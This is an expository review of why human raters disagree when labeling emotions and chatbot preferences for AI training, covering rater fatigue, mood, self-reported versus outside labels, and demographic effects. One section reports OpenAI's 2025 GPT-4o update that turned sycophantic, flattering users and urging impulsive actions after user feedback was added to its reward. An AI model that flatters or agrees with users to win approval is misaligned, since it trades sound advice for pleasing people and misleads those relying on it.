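The reversed verdicts have a similar explanation. The team simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels of low-ratio raters reversed 17 verdicts and panels of high-ratio raters reversed 11. If a filter keeps people who give higher scores, requests just below 50 will move above it, whatever the reason those people score higher. The result is good evidence that filtering changes what counts as harmful, but it does not establish that the people filtered out lacked real opinions.

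### Is consistency a fair test?

People can pass even a proper retest without expressing a preference of their own. Someone who always chooses the longer reply will be consistent, as will a worker who applies a client's rules while disagreeing with them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people may also understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the exam example, the first rater would pick the cool reply every time, even if they would want sympathy themselves. Researchers would discover this only by asking raters how they understood the question.

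A sincere preference can also change. A student may want comfort on the day of the exam results and the rules for retaking it a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B 75% of the time, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. They object to treating such a preference like an answer that depends on the wording or the order of the replies.

They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, since it persists among people who pass attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance. Repeating about 5% of the items would cost about 5% more and give each rater a rough consistency score. It is still unknown whether using these scores improves a reward model. For judgments of tone, it seems safer to use the scores to weight labels than to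 dismiss raters.

### Tiredness and changing standards

The three students who labeled the Setswana tweets agreed much less as the project went on. Their kappa, calculated as if all labels were equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were labeling without much thought. By far the most common disagreement was between "negative" and "neutral", so the students differed mainly over what counts as unpleasant.

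Agreement depended most on timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time have similar energy and apply similar standards. But nobody assigned the timing at random, and the later batches were more spread out and overlapped with university deadlines. Students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and discussing it, even though the software hid their answers from one another.

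Individual standards can shift too. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled phrasing in research papers, including whether it was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second person labeled two batches on different days, and their rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual tiredness is an unlikely cause. The team had analyzed the first batch before the second began, which may have made this rater more alert to annoying phrases.

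Other evidence on fatigue is thin. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of it after about an hour of labeling. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) suggests that fatigue may explain why some layouts of a hate speech task produced worse training data, but does not test this.

### Mood as a source of information

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's theory of affect as information explains how mood affects such judgments. They argued that people often evaluate something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a feeling caused by something unrelated for a reaction to the thing itself. In one study, people in a bad mood, for example because of rainy weather, rated their whole lives as less satisfying. The effect disappeared when the researchers led them to blame the mood on an irrelevant cause. Similarly, one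 of Hettiachchi's interviewees said that on a day when he was annoyed at how sensitive everyone is, he might mark a borderline tweet as "not hate speech".

A bad mood that lowers all of a rater's scores equally doesn't change which response the rater prefers, and neither does general harshness. A mood changes a preference label only if it affects the appeal of one response's tone more than another's.

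### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress come to prefer replies that comfort people immediately, validate their feelings without conditions, and put off giving advice. They draw partly on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. If many raters work under similar stress, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Stress could also have the opposite effect, since an exhausted rater might find lavish sympathy irritating.

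They use a simple calculation to show how a small shift could matter. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall probability of choosing it rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. For two replies that were evenly matched, it goes from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward gap goes from 0 to

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

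A model that started out equally likely to give either reply would then give the comforting one about 65% of the time with β = 0.2 and 77% of the time with β = 0.1.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would leave the shift in place and might not even help much in measuring it, because people who share an employer, a schedule and similar content may give correlated answers. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group and one label per rater, the effective number of independent raters is

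N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The correlation makes the 0.03 shift harder to detect but does not cause or enlarge it. The typical error in an estimated preference share near 50% would be 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters. With 48, it would be 7.2 points, more than twice the size of the shift.

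All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many preference raters work under strain, how much strain changes their choices, or how strongly their answers correlate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer only a hypothesis and a plan for an audit.

The audit would give models 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma or grief, loneliness, neutral facts, and borderline safety cases such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. Researchers would sample at least five replies per prompt and measure how comforting they are. One measure is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect the user toward advice or resources. A reply with four validating sentences and one sentence of advice scores 2.5. If the hypothesis is right, replies to prompts about distress will score high, and replies to neutral prompts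 will score closer to 1.

That pattern would not prove that raters' strain was the cause, because a company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort people in distress. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, and could only test whether the measures work. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu, so any comforting style Tulu picked up might have come from GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a preference could spread this way without further human raters. A direct test of the hypothesis would require raters' work histories, which outsiders do not have, to see whether raters' preference for comforting replies grows with exposure to distressing content.

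### Evidence of strain

Most public evidence of psychological strain among data workers concerns content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research and press reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, little mental health support, insecure contracts, and pressure to keep working while distressed. One worker told Hettiachchi and colleagues in an interview that she had to leave her computer every half hour or so when labeling hate speech, which she didn't need to do with other tasks.

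There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. Safety labeling could strain them too if the same workers do both jobs, but how often that happens isn't publicly known. They may also see distressing material while rating replies, when a user writes about abuse or suicide. Low pay and insecure contracts are common across data work, and the professionals now training models face some of the same insecurity, as Katya did when her project ended abruptly. But losing a contract is a different experience from watching violent videos all day, and may affect someone's taste in replies differently.

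Experiments could settle much of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could retraumatize them. A gentler version could randomly vary pay, breaks or the order of tasks while all raters judge the same pairs of replies.

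## The case that only the person who has the feeling can label it

Even rested, well-paid raters have to guess what somebody else feels. The GoEmotions raters judged which emotions Reddit users were expressing, but nobody asked the users. The raters' answers are third-party labels, because the raters only read the text. A first-party label comes from the person who wrote the text or had the feeling. On the fourth view of disagreement, outside raters answer the wrong question whatever their country, pay or number, and developers should ask the first party instead.

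How far this argument holds depends on what the labels are for. Readers are the right people to ask whether a forum comment will upset readers, but when a chatbot has to recognize that a user is frightened, the user's own answer matters more. In the exam example, the first party is the student who failed, and most raters comparing the warm and cool replies have not recently failed an exam.

### Authors and strangers

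Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the two kinds of label directly. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States across three age groups, two genders and three racial groups. Each user uploaded screenshots of their own recent posts and, for each post, chose every emotion they thought it expressed from the 28 GoEmotions categories. This produced 729 posts.

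Six strangers then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2023 or 2024, also labeled the posts. The researchers compared each group's majority verdict with the author's labels.

They scored the match with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the raters' labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the raters found. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and chose love, excitement and optimism. If raters had chosen love and joy, their precision would be 1/2 and their recall 1/3, and

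F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

F1 ranges from 0, when the labels have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. Li and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each emotion and averaged the results, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters matched to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
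| Unmatched raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Matching raters to authors raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.32, a small but statistically significant gain. This supports the view that ratings reflect the rater's identity, but the effect is small, closing only about 6% of the gap to perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement is too much to expect, since authors might not choose the same labels twice. The language models had only the posts to work from and still did better than the matched raters. Adding the author's age, gender and race barely changed their scores.

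The study matched raters on three broad traits within one country, and its groups were too small to show which trait helped. Sharing a dialect with the author, as the reference raters did in the study of African American tweets, may help more than sharing an age group. A friend of the author would probably do better than a rater matched on either trait.

The models found half of the authors' labels and the matched raters found 29%, with equal precision, so the models' advantage came entirely from recall. Human raters working through 28 categories for $2 a task may stop after the first emotion they notice, so working conditions could explain some of the labels they missed.

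Raters and authors mostly agreed on posts that contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". The worst mismatches included posts with no clear emotional words, like the one about the dove, and Reddit replies that raters saw without the rest of the conversation. In many others, the author chose "neutral" for a post that looked emotional to everyone else.

### What readers have in common

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) found in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* that a majority vote among raters removes very few of their errors about authors' emotions. If raters made these errors just because reading emotions is hard, the errors should be scattered and a vote should remove many of them. The researchers collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 authors in the UK and Ireland. Three raters each tried to reconstruct the author's answers for 1,440 of the posts.

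Readers of the same post tend to interpret it the same way, and their interpretation often differs from the author's. Two readers' emotion labels matched with an average F1 of 0.57, while a reader's labels matched the author's at only 0.47. Taking a majority vote among readers raised the match with the author to 0.48. The gap was larger for joy, with an F1 of 0.82 between readers and 0.58 between reader and author.

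Averaging does not remove a misreading that readers share. If the misreading shifted readers' labels one point away from the author's feeling, and each reader added a personal error of 1.5 points, the average of a hundred readers would still be off by about one point. It would also look very reliable, because another hundred readers would produce almost the same average.

Much of the shared misreading seems to come from missing facts. Authors and readers in this study both described the event behind the post. Between the least similar descriptions and the most similar, readers' F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.61, and their error in judging how pleasant the event had been fell from 1.72 points to 0.99 on a five-point scale. This counts against the strong form of the view, because a reader who knows what happened can work out much of what the author felt.

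Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, found an even larger gap in conversations. In their study, 179 people, mostly students, wrote in Dutch to what they believed was a customer service chatbot, but a person was typing the replies and trying to steer them toward a good, neutral or bad mood. Each participant later labeled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outside raters labeled one conversation from each participant.

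The outside raters agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, but their average agreement with the participants was 0.21. They seldom noticed fear, relief or admiration. In more than 70% of the cases where either group reported one of these feelings, only the participants did. With gratitude, 56% of the cases came only from the outside raters, who probably mistook a customer's polite "thank you" for the feeling.

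The participants were playing customers with invented problems, so their feelings may have been weaker than a real customer's and harder to detect. Even so, a developer who saw only the 0.61 would have had no reason to expect the 0.21.

### Men's emotions

First-party labels can also show that readers understand some people less well than others. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran a range of emotion classifiers on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their mood. They counted how often a classifier's label had the opposite valence to the author's tag, for example positive for a post tagged "angry".

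The classifiers made more of these errors on men's posts. In the team's preplanned analysis, the difference was significant in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and no comparison showed a significantly higher error rate for women. The language models tested had the same weakness, but the team used only models it could run privately, which excluded the large commercial ones.

To see whether human readers do the same, the researchers used an older dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written about a known emotion. Five raters guessed the emotion in each description after the word for it had been removed. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Taking a majority vote lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but slightly widened the gap, from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

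Using raters' labels as the standard of truth would have hidden this gap, because a classifier that missed the same emotions as the raters would have scored as correct. The cause of the gap is still unclear. Men may put less of their feeling into words, or readers may miss the words that men use. Men may also tag their moods less accurately, since they score higher on tests of difficulty in describing feelings.

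### Longer stories and the speaking voice

Some of these failures might occur because the texts are short. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the US and the UK, each about 95 words long. The writers labeled their own emotions, and five outside raters labeled each of 500 accounts.

The outsiders saw slightly less feeling than the people concerned did. For accounts with positive emotions, outsiders chose 3.4 positive labels on average, and the people concerned chose 4.1. For negative emotions the averages were 3.2 and 3.4, and outsiders rated the intensity of negative feelings a little lower. But outsiders were more likely to describe someone as lonely, panicked, guilty or confused. Their F1 against the first-party labels, averaged across emotions, was 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.45 for negative ones. That is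 well above the raters' scores in Li's study but no higher than the 0.47 in Bagdon's, though the three studies used different lists of emotions.

Current language models matched or beat the outside raters on much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.50 for positive emotions and 0.51 for negative ones, and it came closer on intensity. But each model was compared with one rater at a time, not with the average of five. GPT-4o had also assembled the accounts from the participants' answers, which may have made them easier for other models to read. If the models' lead is real, the texts contain evidence of the writer's feelings that people miss. In that case, the claim that only the person can label the feeling is too strong, although measuring the models' performance still required first-party labels.

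Hearing someone speak does not solve the problem either. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outside raters' labels of podcast speech and tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings right afterward. They compared the models' predictions with the speakers' ratings using a correlation that also falls when one set of scores is generally higher or more spread out than the other.

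| What the model had to predict | Outside raters' scores | Speakers' own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arousal, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |

A model trained on outsiders' judgments learned to predict those judgments, and its estimates of activation from voice were almost unrelated to how activated speakers felt. Its valence estimates were closer to what speakers felt, which fits evidence that people share more of their sense of pleasantness than of intensity. One language model's match with speakers' own valence scores rose to 0.8 when they talked about things that mattered to them personally. However, the same model classified which monologues were personal, so it may have selected the ones whose valence it could easily predict.

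### When people misreport their own feelings

If the person is the final authority on their own feelings, no one else can correct their label, even though people are sometimes wrong about themselves. They can mistake a day's bad mood for unhappiness with their whole life. They can also defend a choice they never made, as most participants did when researchers secretly swapped the chatbot replies they were choosing between. Li and colleagues thought some first-party labels looked spurious, but kept them in the data because no outsider can verify what an author felt.

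When speakers rate their feelings also matters. In a second set of recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used, actors rated their own feelings after watching themselves on video. Their valence ratings matched the outside raters' at 0.78, compared with 0.30 for people who had rated themselves just after speaking. Acting exaggerates expression, which probably explains part of the difference. But people watching themselves are also partly outside observers, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the later ratings are more accurate.

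People can also know what they feel but not want to show it. Bagdon's team asked the people who wrote the posts two separate questions: what they had felt during the event and what they had expressed in the post. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Writers often left out negative feelings but rarely added feelings they hadn't had. Where the two answers differed, readers' F1 fell by about 0.25.

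"The author's emotion" can therefore mean either what the author felt or what the post expressed, and Li's team had asked only about the latter. The difference matters for a chatbot because someone who hides distress behind a joke may need help with what they feel, even though they have agreed to talk only about what they expressed. People who hide their feelings from readers may also hide them from researchers, in which case 10% would be an underestimate.

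### Users who rate their own conversations

For preference labels, the first party is the person whose request the chatbot is answering. Anthropic's early raters and PRISM's participants judged replies to their own messages, but researchers had asked them to start those conversations. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company turned to a chatbot when they wanted help, with anything from writing tasks to trouble with a boss, and afterward rated the empathy of every reply. The 695 conversations used models that are now several generations old.

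Conversations with at least one poor reply scored about 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after accounting for the model, the topic and the user's traits. The users' comments also show how much their ratings depended on things outside the text. One user told the chatbot about feeling guilty for suing their sister, and it recommended a mental health professional. A safety reviewer could well approve of that reply, but the user called it "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". Another user took a routine disclaimer about simplified examples as a sign that the chatbot was really trying to understand the request.

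Suh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the users' ratings from the conversations. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the real ratings, and it chose the right level on the five-point scale 49% of the time. Always guessing "very good", the most common rating, would have been right 47% of the time.

Empathy labels nevertheless usually come from outside raters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) draws on a dataset in which 501 people described a difficult personal situation, received a reply, and rated how heard it made them feel. Outside raters later judged how understood and cared for each reply would make such a person feel. The final label was the average of two to four of these guesses, even though the recipients had already rated their own feelings.

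*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, both outsiders and recipients have rated short empathic messages from AI above those from people, mostly in studies where nobody knew who had written what. The paper's own experiments show when that agreement fails. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then the researchers randomly assigned them to one and told them which. After five minutes of chat, only those who had wanted an AI rated its support as better than a person's. An outside rater who reads the transcript sees the same kind of sympathetic reply in both cases and cannot tell whether the recipient wanted it from an AI.

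People can also be comforted by a chatbot's empathy without believing in it. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described it as a simulation, and one said that users can know this and still find it comforting. In other settings, sympathy does little. In the customer service experiment, gratitude made up 11% of the emotions in customers' next messages after the supposed chatbot showed empathy, and 34% after it explained something. The operators may have offered sympathy mainly when they had no solution, but a customer with a lost parcel probably still prefers an explanation.

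### What a thumbs-up rewards

If users know best how a reply made them feel, the obvious next step is to train on their reactions. The main objection is that a reply can feel good and still be bad for the person. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become more sycophantic, pleasing and agreeing with users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

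The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because this feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. The model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

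A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a student who has failed an exam wants to send the teacher a furious email. One reply encourages this and another suggests waiting a day. The encouraging reply scores 0.5 lower than the other on the primary signal and 1.0 higher on user feedback, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. As in the earlier examples, the replies start out equally likely and β is 0.2.

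| Weight on user feedback | Total reward gap | Encouraging replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 8% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 27% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 62% |

Neither signal changes between the rows. Giving more weight to users' reactions also takes weight away from the opposing signal, so the model's behavior can flip quickly. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and later called this "the wrong call".

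That is a serious problem for the first-party view, because the outsiders noticed what the users' ratings didn't show. Its defenders can answer that a thumbs-up is a poor first-party label. It doesn't record whether the user felt understood, amused or merely agreed with, and it comes only from people who bother to press the button. The student knows best whether the encouraging reply felt good, but has no special insight into whether sending the email was wise. Replacing users with paid raters doesn't fully solve the problem, since they can reward agreement too.

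Users' ratings can also undervalue something that helps them. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. The versions differed only in how much empathy they showed. Participants struggled to tell them apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with larger increases in daily steps and a faster rise in people's intention to follow the advice. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but training on these ratings might have removed the version that helped participants most.

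In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. If asked a week later, a student might well be glad the chatbot had advised against the email. But long use can change what people want. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a chatbot every day, and those whose conversations turned personal came to prefer AI more, and other people less, for discussing personal matters. Their satisfaction at the end of the month would partly reflect preferences the chatbot had helped form.

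## How much disagreement follows demographic lines

If ratings mainly reflect raters' identities, people of the same age, race or gender should agree with one another much more than with everyone else. If disagreement comes mostly from individual taste, working conditions or labeling habits, a rater's background should be of little use in predicting their answers. Researchers who have tested this seem to contradict each other, partly because some compared group averages while others tried to predict individuals' ratings.

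### A clear difference that predicts little

Suppose 500 younger and 500 older people rate how offensive the same comment is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 2.75 |
| Older people | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 3.05 |

The gap of 0.3 points is statistically significant. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand surveys. But people within each group differ far more than the two averages do. Each average is 0.15 points from the overall average of 2.90, and the variance of all the scores is 1.64, so age accounts for only

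0.15² / 1.64 = 1.4%

of the variance. A randomly chosen older person gives a higher score than a randomly chosen younger one 46% of the time, a lower score 33% of the time, and the same score 21% of the time. Someone guessing people's scores would typically be off by 1.28 points without knowing their ages and by 1.27 points if they knew them.

Surveying more people would make the gap more statistically significant but would not raise the 1.4%. A developer might still care about the gap, because 40% of the older group gave the comment a 4 or 5, compared with 30% of the younger group.

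### Group differences in POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, looked for such gaps in POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race. In one task, 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, and in another, 506 rated office emails for politeness. Each person rated about 50 items. The remaining participants answered reading questions or rewrote emails. The researchers chose many borderline comments, where they expected a rater's background to matter most.

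They then estimated how much each trait shifted a rating on the five-point scale, holding the item and the rater's other traits constant.

| Raters | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
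| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

Most of these effects are about the size of the gap in the example above, or smaller. Some may come from differences in how people use the rating scale. Black raters and raters in their early 60s rated the comments more offensive and the emails more polite, as they would if they tended to choose higher numbers. That tendency can't explain the scores from raters aged 25 to 29, who rated the comments less offensive and the emails more polite.

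The significance tests also understate the uncertainty. The analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others, so it treated one person's 50 ratings almost as if they came from 50 people. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be about four times as large, by the formula for effective sample size in the section on working conditions. The difference between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would then be indistinguishable from zero. Some of the larger effects of age and education on politeness would probably remain significant.

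Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset. White raters' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4, so the researchers suspect that most of the original raters were White. But the gap could also arise because a representative US sample contains many more White raters, and an average of several ratings is more reliable than a single one. The raters' overall agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29). At that level, if each comment had six White raters and one Black rater, the single Black rating would be expected to correlate with the original scores at only about 0.42, even if both groups judged comments the same way.

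### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is applying a group's average to each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White raters, who may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, although this isn't true of every White rater.

One study tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual ratings. It used data from 5,002 people in the US, who had each judged the toxicity of about 22 social media comments. The basic model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, using one of these traits at a time. A third version had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random, so any benefit could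 come only from the model's larger size.

The real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or the shuffled groups. For women's ratings, the F1 scores (out of 100) were 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order.

This is good evidence that demographics add little once a model has seen a person's own ratings. It is weaker evidence about people whose ratings the model has never seen, because the model was trained on other ratings by everyone it was tested on. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that the dataset covered toxicity in general, and they expect group membership to matter more for comments about the groups themselves.

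### Predicting new raters

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not used in training. They combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five US datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta, to predict each person's rating, using the kind of output layer found in reward models. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

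Demographic traits slightly improved the model's predictions of how raters it had seen in training would judge new texts. Each rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number brought no substantial further gain. For raters the model had not seen in training, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The traits helped with familiar raters but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. Common combinations brought no consistent gain. The model had mostly learned about individuals, but other data would be needed to show the same for people outside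 the US.

### A model that does gain

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about demographics in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and selects two or three of them for each prediction. It bases the selection on the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic traits, so that similar people can share an expert.

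This model had a lower average error than every rival in every demographic group on the largest of five datasets, which has toxicity ratings from 17,172 people. It also did well on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographic traits predicted ratings poorly. Xu and colleagues conclude that their design helps most when raters disagree a lot, demographics predict their ratings, and there are many ratings for each combination of traits.

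These results contrast with those of the 2023 study of the ecological fallacy, even though the toxicity ratings come from the same source. Several differences could explain this. Xu and colleagues had more than three times as many raters, and they combined six traits, including political affiliation, while the 2023 study used one at a time. Also, only 40% of the raters in Xu and colleagues' data overlapped between training and test. A model has no personal history for a new rater, so demographics can contribute more.

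The models in the 2025 study may have failed to predict new raters' ratings partly because they had too little data. Xu and colleagues counted 177 different combinations of traits among the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN. A model can't learn much about what people with the same combination share when most combinations belong to only one or two people.

Demographics may not have caused the newer model's advantage, because the models it was compared with differed in design as well as in the information they received. A comparison with shuffled groups, like the one in 2023, would better isolate the effect of demographics. When the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, their model predicted toxicity about as well as other leading models.

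None of these results contradicts the group differences in POPQUORN. In the example of younger and older raters, a model that learned the age effect perfectly would reduce its typical error by less than 1%. An experiment could easily miss an improvement that small, even though the group averages differ.

### Agreement within groups

Another test is whether people agree more with members of their own group. In the exam example, two raters drawn from the whole pool agree 54.5% of the time, but two from the larger group agree 68% of the time and two from the smaller group 58%. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) asked 543 people in the UK and the US which social meanings, such as support, conflict or fun, they saw in comments from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram. The pattern was much weaker among these real groups.

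For "support" in YouTube comments, the average kappa between raters was 0.51. It was 0.52 among women and 0.47 among men, and 0.55 among British raters and 0.47 among Americans. For "conflict" on Reddit, men agreed slightly more than the whole pool and women slightly less. The platform a comment came from affected the labels more than any demographic trait did. Kappa was implausibly high for rarely used labels, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the individual values.

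Judgments about how to behave in emotional situations also look similar across groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had 550 people choose between two courses of action in more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is, and must decide whether to admit it. (Ninety percent preferred hiding the fear.)

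In the dilemmas about empathy, raters from England, the US and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Age differences were also modest, with people under 35 choosing it 47% of the time and older groups 41% to 42%.

These averages could hide disagreements about particular dilemmas. If women favored the empathetic action in one dilemma and men favored it in the next, both groups could have the same overall rate. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that rates were stable across groups, but testing whether the groups make the same choices would require comparing them dilemma by dilemma. Most of the raters were from the US and the UK, so the similar rates across nationalities cover a narrow range of cultures.

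### How much depends on the rater

Individuals can differ a lot even if demographic groups differ little. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, estimated how much individuals differ in an experiment with 641 people. Each participant read five short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, drawn from a set of 100. People wrote 50 of the 100, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Participants rated each piece on five-point scales for overall quality and three kinds of empathy.

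| What people rated | Variance due to the rater | Variance due to the text | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| Recognizing the friend's feelings | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| Sharing the friend's feelings | 32% | 19% | 49% |
| Wanting to help | 29% | 21% | 50% |

Ratings therefore depended more on the rater than on the piece of advice. But the texts were unusually alike, because all were advice about breakups and the researchers had picked those that seemed most human. The text would account for a larger share of the variation in ratings if the set included insults as well as comfort. The analysis also counted the difference between human and AI writing separately, which reduces the text's share.

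The rater's share of the variance reflects how generously each person rates in general. Demographics could explain some of it, but probably not much. If two equally large groups differed by 0.3 points on average on these scales, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1, group membership would account for about 2% of the variance, compared with roughly 30% for the individual rater.

Being generally harsh or generous doesn't change which reply a rater prefers. Preference labels depend on which replies particular people like. These individual tastes are part of the remaining variation, along with inattention and passing moods. Festor and colleagues' data cannot separate lasting tastes from these other causes because no one rated the same text twice. Separating them would require asking the same people to rate the same texts again.

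### Disagreements that come from labeling

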